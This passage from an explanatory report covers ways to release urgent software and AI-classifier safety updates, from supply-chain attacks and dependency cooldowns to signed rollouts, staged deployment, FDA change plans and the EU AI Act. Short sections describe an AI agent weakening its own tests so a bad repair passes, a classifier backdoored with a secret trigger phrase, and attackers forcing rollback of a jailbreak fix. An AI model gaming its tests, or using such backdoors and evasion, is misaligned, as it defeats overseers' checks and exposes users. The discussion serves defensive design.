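None of these changes requires a manager to sign off each update. CrowdStrike did hire two outside firms to review the sensor's code and release process, where people have time to use their judgement. In *Testimony of Adam Meyers* (Meyers, 2024), the company says it aims to prevent a repeat without weakening its protection against fast-changing threats.

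The change in the last row moves part of the decision to customers by giving each one its own approval gate. A hospital can now hold new rules back from its most sensitive machines, but those machines can't detect the newest attacks until it lets the rules through. Meyers told the committee that CrowdStrike cannot override that choice, even for an urgent threat.

### SolarWinds: a valid signature on an attacker's code

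CrowdStrike's own staff wrote the rule that crashed its customers' machines, but in the SolarWinds attack, discovered in December 2020, intruders added code to a legitimate update. SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. The intruders, whom the US government later linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service, broke into the system that built Orion from its source code. When a build started, their malware replaced a file with one containing a back door, then restored the original afterwards. SolarWinds signed the result and began distributing it in March 2020. Up to 18,000 customers installed it.

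The signature was genuine. It proved that SolarWinds had built the update and that nobody had altered it after signing, but the intruders had made their change before that. Checking the signature gave customers more reason to trust the update but did not protect them.

A human approver at SolarWinds would also have struggled to catch the back door. It wasn't in the stored source code, so a reviewer could have read every line without finding it, and a manager who signed off would have approved the same compromised program. To catch it, someone had to compare the finished program with the source code it was supposed to come from.

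Releasing the updates in stages or waiting to install them would not have helped much either. A customer that tested Orion updates for a month before installing them would still have ended up with the back door. It stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation and then disguised its messages as normal Orion traffic. The intruders exploited it at only about 100 companies and nine US government agencies, so most customers had no damage to notice. The security company FireEye found the back door while investigating a break-in to its own network, almost nine months after the first update that contained it.

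Attackers still exploit this kind of trust. *Dependency cooldowns* (Schneider, 2026) describes a May 2026 attack on TanStack, a collection of free JavaScript tools. The attackers published 84 malicious versions through the project's trusted-publisher identity, which is meant to show that a release comes from the project.

### Waiting a week before installing a package

Most programs depend on packages, pieces of code that other people publish for reuse. Anyone who controls a package's account on a public registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python, can release a new version in seconds. Tools such as GitHub's Dependabot then propose the update to projects that use the package, and some projects accept it automatically. An attacker who steals a maintainer's password can therefore reach thousands of projects before anyone reviews the new code.

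A dependency cooldown is a rule against installing a new version until it has been public for a set time, often a week. William Woodruff, a security engineer, argued for cooldowns in November 2025 using ten past attacks. In eight of them, someone stopped the attackers in less than a week. He concluded that a seven-day wait would have kept most of the attacks from reaching users, and that a 14-day wait would have stopped all but one, according to passages quoted in *on dependency cooldowns* (2025), a critical reply. The exception was presumably the back door in xz, a compression tool, which went unnoticed for five weeks.

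Ten attacks are a small sample. Even if Woodruff had picked them at random, the true share of attacks stopped within a week could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 97%. Known attacks are also unrepresentative, because the list can't include attacks nobody has found yet. Arghire (2026), in *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads*, reports on eight malicious packages that attackers had published since August 2023. Any that went unnoticed for more than a week would have outlasted the usual cooldown.

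The attack that best fits Woodruff's argument came on 31 March 2026, when someone took over an npm account and published malicious versions of axios, a popular JavaScript library. These versions installed a program that let the attacker control the victim's computer remotely. According to *patch fast let it bake*, a personal blog post, the security company Socket flagged the malicious package about six minutes after publication, and it stayed available for about three hours. Datadog Security Labs' *Dependency cooldowns* concludes that a one-day wait would have blocked the attack.

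Nesbitt's *package managers need to cool down* (2026) counts five JavaScript package managers that added support for cooldowns within six months. But *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that only 135 of 1,462 popular projects using Dependabot had adopted its cooldown by the end of April 2026. Dependabot has since made a three-day wait the default, so adoption must now be much higher.

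Seven days was the most common cooldown in the study, but that doesn't show that a week is the best length. Of the 75 adoptions made purely for security, 43 followed a warning from a tool that checks a project's settings. One such tool, zizmor, by default flags any cooldown shorter than seven days, so many developers may have chosen that length just to clear the warning.

The wait also delays many harmless updates. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes a company gate that refused 71 downloads in its first twelve days. The ones Jurković checked were all normal releases. If a company's existing versions work well, those refusals may do almost no harm.

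### Urgent fixes, and who goes first

The most serious objection to a cooldown is that it also delays security fixes. To avoid this, Dependabot ignores its cooldown for security updates, and Hex, the package manager for Elixir, lifts the wait automatically if someone has published a security warning about the installed version. These exceptions work only once a warning has been published, so if a maintainer fixes a flaw and announces it a week later, users of the old version are left waiting for the fix.

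An attacker can also misuse the exception. The reply to Woodruff describes how someone who controls a package could publish a poisoned version and then report a flaw in the previous one. The tools would treat the poisoned version as an urgent fix and install it at once. A person could help by checking whether the reported flaw is real and whether the new code fixes it. This check takes far less than a week, and few updates would need it.

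The other complaint is that someone has to go first. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* describes people who haven't set a cooldown as "unpaid, inadvertent beta testers" for everyone else. In 2002, readers of LWN made the same complaint about patching. The complaint is partly right, since an engineer found the xz back door only after noticing that a computer with the new version was running slowly. If everyone had waited, the back door might have been found later. But Socket took six minutes to warn about axios, which suggests that security companies can find some malicious packages by scanning them, without waiting for victims.

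The free-rider essay proposes making the registry hold each new version in a queue before anyone can install it. Scanners could examine the code during the wait, and nobody would have to test it by installing it first. Holding every release would also delay urgent fixes for everyone, so the registry would need its own exception for them and someone trustworthy to grant it.

Attackers may also adapt. If most companies wait a week, an attacker can write code that does nothing suspicious for eight days. The SolarWinds intruders' code lay dormant for up to two weeks. A scanner may still recognise such code, but nobody will notice its effects before companies install it. The reply to Woodruff recommends limiting what packages can do instead, for instance by blocking them from reading passwords or contacting outside servers during installation. Such limits would reduce the damage however long an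 attacker waits, and a company can combine them with a cooldown.

### When waiting protects

An invented example shows how the best delay depends on the version already installed. Suppose one new version in 10,000 is malicious and would do 10,000 units of harm, so installing a new version immediately has an expected loss of 1 unit. Other people find 60% of the malicious versions within a day and 80% within a week. The table shows the expected loss that remains after waiting plus the loss from keeping the old version in the meantime.

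| State of the installed version | Install now | Wait 1 day | Wait 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No known flaw | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Minor flaw, costing 0.1 a day | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Flaw under attack, costing 2 a day | 1.0 | 2.4 | 14.2 |

Waiting the full week is best when the installed version has no known flaw. If it has a minor flaw, waiting one day gives most of the benefit, and the other six days do more harm than good. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, any wait is a mistake, even though the new version could be malicious. *patch fast let it bake* similarly recommends installing fixes for known flaws quickly and letting other releases wait.

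The table depends on other people finding the malicious versions. If nobody else examines the update, the expected loss from installing it is still 1 after a week, and waiting only adds the loss from the old version. The same is true of an AI company's new safety classifier if it sits in a queue and nobody examines it. Waiting may not help much with an obscure package that has a dozen users, because seven days can easily pass without anyone looking at it.

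A cooldown therefore shouldn't count as human approval. The timer lets every version through on the eighth day unless someone has removed it, whereas a reviewer can refuse a bad version or release a good one early. Linux distributions such as Debian combine the two. A volunteer maintainer prepares each new version, which then usually spends 2 to 10 days in a version of Debian called "unstable" before moving to "testing". The stable version, which most servers use, gets new software only through a separate and slower process. The xz back door got past the maintainers into both early versions, but the delay gave someone time to discover it before it reached the stable one.

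Nesbitt argues against adding another cooldown to systems like Debian's, because people already check the updates and another wait would delay security patches. An AI company could apply the same reasoning to the Friday jailbreak. Its engineers can keep a week's cooldown on outside packages and still release the corrected classifier on Saturday if they build it with package versions already in use. Otherwise, the rushed fix could include a malicious package published that morning.

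## Signed automated rollout: how it works and what it can miss

The Friday fix could also go live without waiting for a manager. In a signed automated rollout, software releases any change that carries cryptographic proof of where it came from and which tests it passed. People decide beforehand what proof to require, and the software can check it in seconds at any time.

### What a signature proves

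A digital signature starts with a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing a single number in a model's weights gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files that share one. The signer has two mathematically linked keys. The private key, which the signer keeps secret, turns the fingerprint into a signature. Anyone can use the public key to check that the signature belongs to that file, but only the private key can make a valid one.

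A valid signature therefore shows that someone with access to the private key signed exactly this file, but not who that person was or whether the file is safe. SolarWinds itself signed the code its intruders had inserted, so they didn't need to forge a signature.

### A chain of signed records

A company can get better evidence by signing a record of each step that produced the finished file. For a new safety classifier, the deployment system (the software that puts new versions on live servers) might require three signed records.

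| Record | What signs it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The system that stores the code, after a second engineer approves | Someone reviewed the training code and data |
| Build | The training system | This classifier came from that code and data |
| Test results | A separate test system | This classifier passed the current tests |

Each record identifies the file by its hash, so nobody can use one version's test results to release another. The test record must also include the test set's version. Otherwise, someone could run last year's easier tests and submit a genuine pass.

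Several open projects provide the parts for signed automated rollout. in-toto is a standard format for such records, in which each statement ties a file's hash to a claim about the file. A project's owner can also sign a plan listing the required steps and who may perform them. Software then checks the records against the plan.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of industry guidelines for grading how well an organisation protects this process. Higher levels require a build system that is harder to tamper with, so that an intruder can't easily forge its records. In November 2025, SLSA added a Source Track, which covers how people write, review and manage the code (SLSA, 2025).

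SLSA's guiding idea is to have experts examine a few systems closely and let software check everything those systems produce. Human approval then applies mainly to those systems and much less to each change. SLSA's example of internal use is Google's Binary Authorization for Borg, which checks programs before they run on Google's computing clusters.

Anyone who copies a signing key can sign with it until the owner notices. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids long-lived keys. A person or an automated job proves its identity through an existing login and receives a certificate that expires within minutes. Sigstore records the signature in a public log, where the owner of the identity can look for signatures it didn't make.

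### Keeping servers on the right version

An attacker can also do harm with a genuine file. If a server accepts any classifier with a valid signature, an attacker who controls its downloads can send it last month's version, which still has the flaw that the update fixes. The attacker could also keep telling the server that no update exists.

The Update Framework (TUF) is a design for update systems that resists both attacks. It divides authority among four roles, which TUF's *Roles and metadata* describes.

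| Role | What it signs | Where its keys can be |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that each role may use | Offline |
| Targets | The list of files that servers may install | Offline |
| Snapshot | The current version of every such list | Offline |
| Timestamp | A frequently renewed pointer to the latest snapshot | Online, for automatic use |

All of these documents expire, so a server that can't get a fresh timestamp can detect that something is blocking its updates. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls these regular timestamps "by far the most controversial part of TUF" because they address a fairly narrow threat. They seem more worthwhile for a safety repair, since a server that misses the new classifier because of an ordinary fault is as exposed as one whose updates an attacker is blocking.

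TUF also stops a server from accepting an older version of the signed list than it has already seen, so an attacker can't roll the server back by replaying an old list. A company can still withdraw a bad classifier by signing a new list, with a higher version number, that names the old file.

Any role can require several signatures, and the number it needs is its threshold. A threshold can guard against stolen keys and still allow for absent managers. Suppose five people hold keys and each has a 70% chance of being reachable on a Saturday. Two particular people will both be reachable 49% of the time, but at least two of the five will be reachable 97% of the time. A company can therefore require two human signatures and rarely have to wait until Monday, though the 97% figure would be lower on a public holiday, when many keyholders may be away together.

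The Update Framework (TUF) conflicts with fully automatic release because its specification forbids using an automated key to authorise the files that servers install. Software can renew the timestamp by itself, but authorising a new classifier requires a key kept offline, and so in practice a person. A company could compromise by using its offline keys to authorise one automated key for classifiers only. Someone who stole that key couldn't replace the model or its system prompt, and the company could revoke the key's permission. But the thief could still release a classifier that blocks nothing, which TUF's rule is meant to prevent.

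### Signing models and prompts

Signatures matter more for models than for ordinary programs, because nobody can read a model's weights to check for tampering. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released a tool for signing models and then a standard format. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signer lists the hash of every file in a model and signs the list. If someone alters or swaps a file, the signature check fails.

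NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that since March 2025 the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue. Maruseac, who leads the OpenSSF group and now works at OpenAI, says in OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026) that the same software can sign datasets and the instruction files that AI agents read, with almost no changes. A system prompt is also a text file, so a company could presumably sign its prompts this way.

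Signed test results are less developed. As of July 2026, a signature file in this format could hold only one claim, so a model with dozens of test results needed dozens of extra files. OpenSSF plans to combine these files in version 2. One proposal puts each claim on its own line, but Maruseac warns that someone could then delete a line. If the deleted line reported a failed biology test, the remaining claims would all be favorable. A deployment system should therefore have its own list of required results and reject a classifier if any of them is missing.

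Signing the finished model also comes too late for some attacks. Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' work by tampering with a checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model. Training then resumed from the damaged copy. A signature on the final model would still have been valid, so a company needs to sign its checkpoints too.

### Amazon's automated releases

Amazon has released software largely automatically for years. Its cloud-computing business, AWS, submitted a 2020 article about the process by one of its engineers, Clare Liguori, to NIST, the US standards agency (AWS, 2021). Amazon's developers once spent hours or days managing releases. Now a teammate reviews each change before it joins the main copy of the code, and nobody has to approve it again. The release software blocks any change that hasn't had this review.

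Software builds and signs the new version, then tests it in several trial environments. The release begins in a region with few requests. In each region, it starts with "one box", such as a single machine, which normally handles at most 10% of the traffic there. The software then monitors the release for at least an hour after each one-box stage, at least 12 hours after the first region, and at least two to four hours after each later group of regions. If an alarm reports too many errors or slow responses, the software restores the previous version, often before the on-call engineer starts investigating. Configuration changes go through the same kind of process, unlike CrowdStrike's detection rules before July 2024.

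AWS puts the total at more than 150 million deployments a year, or about five every second, which is too many for any change board to review. Liguori gives no failure rates from before and after automation, so her account shows that automatic release can work on a huge scale, but not how much safer or riskier it made Amazon's services.

Amazon's normal schedule would be far too slow for the Friday case. A typical change takes four or five business days to reach every region, and the software doesn't start releases at weekends, when engineers are slower to respond. A classifier finished on Saturday would start its rollout on Monday and reach the last users on Thursday or Friday, days later than if a manager approved it for everyone on Monday morning.

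For urgent changes, such as security fixes, Amazon shortens the waiting periods. But it also requires review by Principal Engineers, who have long experience of running systems safely, and the team watches the release as it happens. Amazon presumably adds this human scrutiny because fewer problems show up during a shorter wait. An AI company that wants to release a classifier within hours faces the same trade-off between waiting and human review.

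### The reported return of senior sign-off

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's retail business would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes (Rogelberg, 2026, *Proceed with caution*). A series of outages had prompted the move. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites the newspaper's account of four severe incidents in one week, including six hours when shoppers couldn't check out or see prices. An internal document at first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone removed the reference before the meeting to discuss the incidents.

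Amazon says the report of new approval requirements is false. It says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved code written by AI. In that one incident, according to Amazon, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have.

Amazon seems to have slowed some changes. NDTV, citing Business Insider, quotes an internal document announcing temporary "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the retail site, about 335 systems. That friction could take many forms besides senior sign-off, so the document doesn't settle the dispute. After a separate incident involving its coding tool Kiro, Amazon openly added mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

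Amazon hasn't said whether the faulty changes went through the usual release stages, so none of this shows that automated release failed. If Amazon's explanation is right, the main problem was that one mistake could affect too much at once, which staged release is supposed to prevent. Either way, adding temporary checks to the 335 systems where failures do the most damage is a reasonable response.

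### One classifier update on a Saturday

In the Friday case, an AI company with a signed automated rollout might handle the jailbreak like this. The training and testing times are close to Anthropic's in 2025, and the other times are invented.

| Time | Step | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 9:00 | Confirm the reported jailbreak and read the training examples | On-call engineer |
| 9:30 | Train the new classifier and sign a record of the code and data | Software |
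| 10:10 | Test it on attacks, harmless requests and the whole system, and sign the results | Software |
| 12:00 | Check all the records and release to 1% of users | Software |
| 12:30 | Widen to 10% | Software, unless someone stops it |
| 13:30 | Widen to everyone | Software, unless someone stops it |
| Monday 9:00 | Read a sample of newly blocked requests, then keep, change or withdraw the classifier | Manager |

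Before any of this, people have to decide how far an automatic release may change the system's behaviour. The limits might be:

- The reported jailbreak and unseen variations of it succeed in at most 2% of attempts.
- The score on each earlier type of attack stays within one point of the best so far.
- The share of harmless requests that the classifier blocks rises by at most 0.02 percentage points overall, and by at most one point for groups such as nurses and chemistry students.
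- The new classifier allows at most one in 1,000 of the requests that the old one blocked.

The last limit makes sure the update is a tightening change. If the classifier exceeds any limit, the software sends it to the on-call engineer, who may find a good reason for the difference. But the engineer shouldn't be able to raise the limit alone, because a looser limit would also apply to every later release.

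People also hold the keys that authorise the training, test and deployment systems, and anyone on duty can stop a release. Stopping a release should be easier than starting one, but it can do harm when the release fixes a problem. Whoever stops a release should therefore have to call someone who can decide what to do next.

The manager's review on Monday is still useful. If the new classifier wrongly refuses 1,000 homework questions a day, students will have had nearly 2,000 refusals by then. These are a nuisance, but they stop when the manager withdraws the update. Review after release therefore suits changes that tighten restrictions, but it is a poor substitute for prior approval of changes that loosen them, because those can do permanent harm over a weekend.

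The stages themselves leave people exposed, because the old classifier still handles 99% of users for the first half hour and 90% for the next hour. Together, the two stages are equivalent to leaving everyone exposed for 1.4 hours, compared with 45 hours if the company waits for the manager. If each stage lasted a day, the total would also be about 45 hours, and automating would not reduce exposure.

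Even 1.4 hours is optimistic. If the company assigns the new classifier to a random 10% of conversations, an attacker who gets it can start another conversation and will probably get the old one. Assigning it by account makes this harder, but an attacker can open several accounts. The company could partly compensate by lowering the old classifier's blocking threshold for everyone still using it, although some of them would get unnecessary refusals for an hour or two.

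### How many conversations a stage needs

Rollouts happen in stages because tests can't cover everything. Brooker (2022), an engineer at Amazon, writes that the real world is "more complex and weirder" than any testing programme. But a small stage can only reveal problems that occur in it.

Suppose an update causes a harm in one conversation in 10,000. A rollout stage needs about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of including at least one case, because the chance that all of them are free of the harm is 0.9999^30,000, or about 5%. For any rare harm, the number needed for the same chance is roughly three divided by the harm's frequency.

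Monitoring may not recognise every case. If it recognises only half, the stage needs twice as many conversations.

| Frequency of the harm | Every case recognised | Half recognised | One in ten recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 6 million | 30 million |

On a service with 10 million conversations a day, half an hour at 1% covers about 2,100 conversations, which gives only a 19% chance of including a harm that occurs once in 10,000. An hour at 10% covers about 42,000 and raises the chance to 98%. The 1% stage in the Saturday schedule can therefore reveal little besides crashes and gross errors. It would have to last about seven hours to have a 95% chance of including the one-in-10,000 harm, and almost everyone would stay exposed to the jailbreak during that time. It would have to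 last 300 days to have the same chance of catching a one-in-a-million harm that monitoring detects one time in ten.

A single case may not be enough to raise the alarm, either. If the old version caused the same harm once in 10,000 conversations and the new one causes it twice in 10,000, engineers have to detect an increase in the rate. Even if monitoring recognised every case, an alarm with a 5% false-alarm rate would need about 170,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of detecting the doubling.

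A harm that affects only one group takes even longer to find. If it occurs only in Swahili, and 0.1% of conversations are in Swahili, the stage needs an average of 1,000 conversations to get one that could reveal the harm. Amazon handles a similar problem by requiring both a minimum time and a minimum number of requests of a particular type before a release can widen. An AI company could require a minimum number of conversations in each language. It might have to release an urgent fix before reaching those minimums and keep counting afterwards.

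More traffic helps only if someone is measuring the harm, and nobody was measuring flattery in GPT-4o's April 2025 update. Some possible effects of flattery, such as growing dependence on the chatbot, may take weeks to appear. No one has a reliable alarm for such harms, which is a strong reason to keep changes to a model's personality out of a fast automatic process. This problem matters less for a safety classifier, which only allows or blocks requests, although people it wrongly blocks may leave without complaining.

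### Valid records for malicious code

In the TanStack attack of May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious packages, all with valid signed build records. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) describes how they got their code into a cache, a store of files that the project's release process reused. When the process ran, the code searched the machine's memory, took the temporary credential that the process used to identify itself, and published the packages directly. The records correctly named TanStack's repository and release process, but SLSA concludes that they did not protect users.

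The packages met Build Level 3, the highest level SLSA currently defines for builds, which Kurmi (2026) calls "extremely rare". Sigstore's short-lived certificates did not help, because the attackers stole the credential while it was in use. Kurmi's company, StepSecurity, detected the attack with an AI tool that analyses packages. A deployment system could likewise require a scan by an independent tool before it accepts outside code.

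Three weeks later, an intruder used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to add malicious code without review. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that Red Hat's own process then built at least 32 packages with valid records. A deployment system that also required signed proof of review would have rejected these packages, unless the intruder could forge the proof. It probably wouldn't have stopped the TanStack packages, because their records pointed to the project's legitimate source.

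Automation makes a stolen credential more dangerous. An intruder who controls the signing system can release changes to every server at any hour, whereas deceiving a manager gets one bad change approved. The company can limit this risk by giving the training, test and deployment systems separate credentials. The deployment servers should also enforce the stages themselves, so that even a fully signed classifier reaches only 1% of users at first. An intruder who controls the deployment system can still skip the stages, and then only monitoring from outside that system will help.

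An attack that is harder to detect is training the classifier to allow anything that contains a secret phrase. The classifier could have an accurate build record and pass every test, because nobody would think to test that phrase. A manager reading the results on Monday would miss it too. Reviewing the training data might reveal the attack, but checking signatures would not, and nobody has a reliable way to find such a phrase in the weights.

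### When rollback does the attacker's work

If an update repairs a flaw, automatic rollback reopens it, and a successful repair can itself trigger the rollback. If people keep trying the posted jailbreak, a classifier that blocks it will refuse more requests than the old one did, and the increase may set off an alarm meant to detect faults. An attacker could trigger the rollback deliberately. Suppose the alarm goes off when refusals in the 10% stage rise by 0.1 percentage points. If that stage handles 42,000 conversations an hour, about 42 extra refusals in an hour are enough, and an attacker could easily cause that many. Counting accounts instead of requests, and ignoring very new accounts, would make the attack harder but not impossible.

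The response should therefore depend on the alarm. If the new classifier crashes, the software should restore the old one immediately, with a lower blocking threshold as a stopgap. If refusals rise, the software should pause the release at its current stage and call the on-call engineer, who can read some of the blocked requests and check whether they came from attackers or students. This check takes perhaps 15 minutes and is one of the few points in an automatic release where a person's judgement is clearly worth the wait.

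### When one AI writes the change and the tests

All of this depends on the tests being good evidence, which is less certain if the same AI model writes both the repair and its tests. A model that misunderstands the jailbreak may make the same mistake in both. Suppose 20 of 100 AI-written changes are harmful. If independent tests catch 90% of them, two go live. If tests by the same model catch only 60%, eight do. The signed records look the same in both cases because they include the fact that a change passed, but not how likely the tests were to catch a harmful one.

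The company can have a different team write the tests and keep some of them where the model can't read them. It can also require the test record to name whoever wrote the tests, and make the deployment system reject a change if the same person wrote both the change and the tests. If an AI agent has access to the release process, the company should treat any change to the tests or limits as a loosening change that needs human approval, since weakening a test is an easy way to make a bad repair pass.

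Using a second AI model as the tester helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two models trained on similar data may miss the same faults, and no AI company appears to have published how often this happens with changes to a safety classifier. Until a company has measured this for its own models, perhaps by planting faults, it should keep a person involved in choosing the tests, which can be done well before the rollout.

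## Approving a plan of changes in advance: medical devices and the EU AI Act

In the Saturday schedule, the company set its own limits on what software could release. For medical software, a regulator can agree limits on changes with the manufacturer in advance. A change within those limits is a pre-approved change, meaning an authority has already accepted changes of that kind. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed system for approving changes this way.

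### The FDA's change control plans

The FDA evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that manufacturers generally have to make a new submission to change a device already on sale. For most AI devices, the submission is a 510(k), an application showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer's answers.

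Manufacturers have mostly responded by not changing their models. The FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices by June 2026, but according to *AEGIS*, a proposal for governing medical AI, they are generally locked after authorisation. If a hospital's patients or scanners change, a locked model can slowly become less accurate. The FDA's database of adverse events can't capture this, because a gradual decline is not a reportable event.

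Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve planned changes to a medical device when it approves the device. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with three parts, which the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes in detail. The agency kept all three parts when it reissued the guidance in August 2025.

One of the FDA's examples is software that reads chest X-rays of hospital patients with feeding tubes. It moves an X-ray up the radiologist's queue if the image may show a misplaced tube. The manufacturer wants to retrain the software so that it catches more misplaced tubes and works with more X-ray machines. The FDA leaves the accuracy figures blank, so the numbers here are invented.

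| Part of the plan | What it contains | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change and the performance it must reach | Raise the share of misplaced tubes caught from 90% to 94%; add new X-ray machines |
| Modification protocol | The data, retraining method, tests, pass marks and release procedure | Test on 500 misplaced tubes that the model has never seen; wrongly flag at most 10% of correctly placed tubes |
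| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change and of all of them together | Retraining might help adults but make results worse for children, so test children separately |

As with safety classifiers, a small test can mislead, so the plan should specify the size of the test as well as the pass mark. The old version caught 90% of misplaced tubes. A retrained model that catches 470 of 500 is almost certainly better, but one that catches 47 of 50 might be worse, even though both score 94%.

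A version that passes can go to hospitals without another application. The manufacturer updates the labelling, tells users and keeps a record. If a version fails because of the change, the manufacturer must record the failure and cannot release that version. The FDA also wants each new version compared with both the original device and the previous version. The comparison with the original would reveal a slow decline that Sangfor could miss by comparing each classifier with the one before it.

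### What falls outside the plan

In the same example, the manufacturer uses its X-rays to train the model to spot pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The new function is as accurate as the tube reader but still needs a new application, because the plan didn't include it. This is reasonable, since the FDA hasn't considered what happens to a patient when the software misses a collapsed lung.

A planned change can also fall outside the approved plan if the manufacturer carries it out differently. In another example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but tests it against a different reference standard (the source of the correct answers) because it can't use the agreed one. The FDA would require a new application.

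Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, has been updated this way. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the retrained version had to meet the accuracy targets set for the original device. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets, and the developers had to confirm before release that the new version was no worse for subgroups of patients.

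If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device generally becomes illegal to sell, and the FDA can seize it or go to court. An AI company that exceeds its own release limits normally faces no comparable consequences, unless it has promised a regulator or its customers to stay within those limits.

### Few plans and little public detail

*Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) searched FDA databases for AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. Of 794 devices, 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026). The researchers called the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and could not identify what was keeping manufacturers from using the plans.

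Other counts differ. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found plans for 22 radiology devices from 2025 alone. Their total of 50 is more than Dabek and colleagues found in all three years, so the studies must differ in what they counted or how reliably they found it. The radiology researchers had to resolve conflicts between the FDA's database and its published summaries for 9 of their 34 devices. Most AI devices have no plan under any of these counts.

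The public can see only part of what the FDA approved. Dabek and colleagues checked whether four elements of each plan were public: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how users would learn of a change. All four were public for 72% of the plans. In the radiology review, public documents scored an average of 5 on a scale of 0 to 8. None of the summaries described continuous performance monitoring or how far performance would have to fall to trigger retraining.

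These scores measure what the summaries disclose. The full plans may be better, because manufacturers can leave trade secrets out of the summaries. Neither study shows whether devices updated under a plan harm fewer patients than devices that need a new application for each change, so for now the case for the plans depends more on their design than on results.

### Security patches for devices

The FDA's 2016 guidance, *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, generally lets manufacturers release routine security patches without prior review. The agency's 2017 guidance on software changes adds two exceptions to the requirement for a new 510(k). One covers changes made only to strengthen cybersecurity that have no other effect on the device. The other covers restoring changes, which only return the device to its most recently cleared specification.

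The 2016 guidance gives manufacturers an incentive to quickly fix flaws that could seriously harm patients. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce its usual reporting rule if nobody is known to have died or been seriously harmed, and if the manufacturer warns customers within 30 days, fixes the flaw within 60, and belongs to a group that shares information about such flaws. CISA now gives federal agencies only three days for the worst flaws, but a device maker may have to test the patch on equipment that keeps patients alive.

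The security exception would rarely cover a retrained AI model, because retraining a model to resist malicious prompts may also change its answers to ordinary questions. Adding a safety classifier may cause a similar problem if it blocks a nurse's question about a drug overdose. Replacing a faulty encryption library, by contrast, can leave a device's medical behaviour unchanged. A manufacturer that expects to retrain a model against attacks would do better to include that retraining in its change control plan.

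### Substantial modification in the EU

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, must first complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. *Recital 128* gives a new operating system as an example of a change that may affect compliance.

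Article 43(4) exempts some changes to systems that continue to learn after release. If the provider determined a change in advance and described it in the technical documentation for the initial assessment, it isn't a substantial modification and needs no new assessment. The exemption doesn't mention systems that engineers retrain by hand. But the Act's definition of a substantial modification already excludes changes planned in the initial assessment, so scheduled retraining by hand probably needs no new assessment either.

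For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including recruitment, the provider carries out any new assessment itself. An outside body must assess high-risk AI in medical devices, so a new assessment is more likely to cause delay there.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act also does not specify how detailed the plan must be. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) describes this as a strategic choice for providers, because a broader initial assessment leaves fewer later changes that need a new one. (CERRE is a research centre whose members include regulators and technology companies.) A recruitment company might declare in advance that it will "update the ranking model to improve quality", which could cover almost any change. The FDA asks for a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and FDA staff read the plan.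 When a European provider assesses itself, nobody outside the company reads the plan unless an authority investigates later.

CERRE also describes a harmful change that stays within its plan. In its hypothetical hospital, one program estimates each patient's risk before surgery. A second program monitors patients afterwards and waits longer to sound an alarm for those the first one rated low-risk. The first program's vendor recalibrates it under a declared plan and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The second program now receives scores on a different scale from the ones it was tested with, and may miss patients who are getting worse. An AI company could cause the same kind of problem by recalibrating a classifier whose scores also decide which model answers a request. The plan should therefore require a test of everything that uses the changed part's output.

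These rules were due to apply from August 2026. CERRE reports that EU lawmakers agreed in May to postpone them to fixed dates in late 2027 or 2028 but had not formally adopted the agreement by June. The EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

### Changing a general-purpose model

A chatbot is not usually a high-risk system in itself. The model behind it comes under the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. Companies can show that they follow those rules by adhering to the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The Code's safety and security chapter covers only the most powerful models, which the Act classifies as posing a systemic risk.

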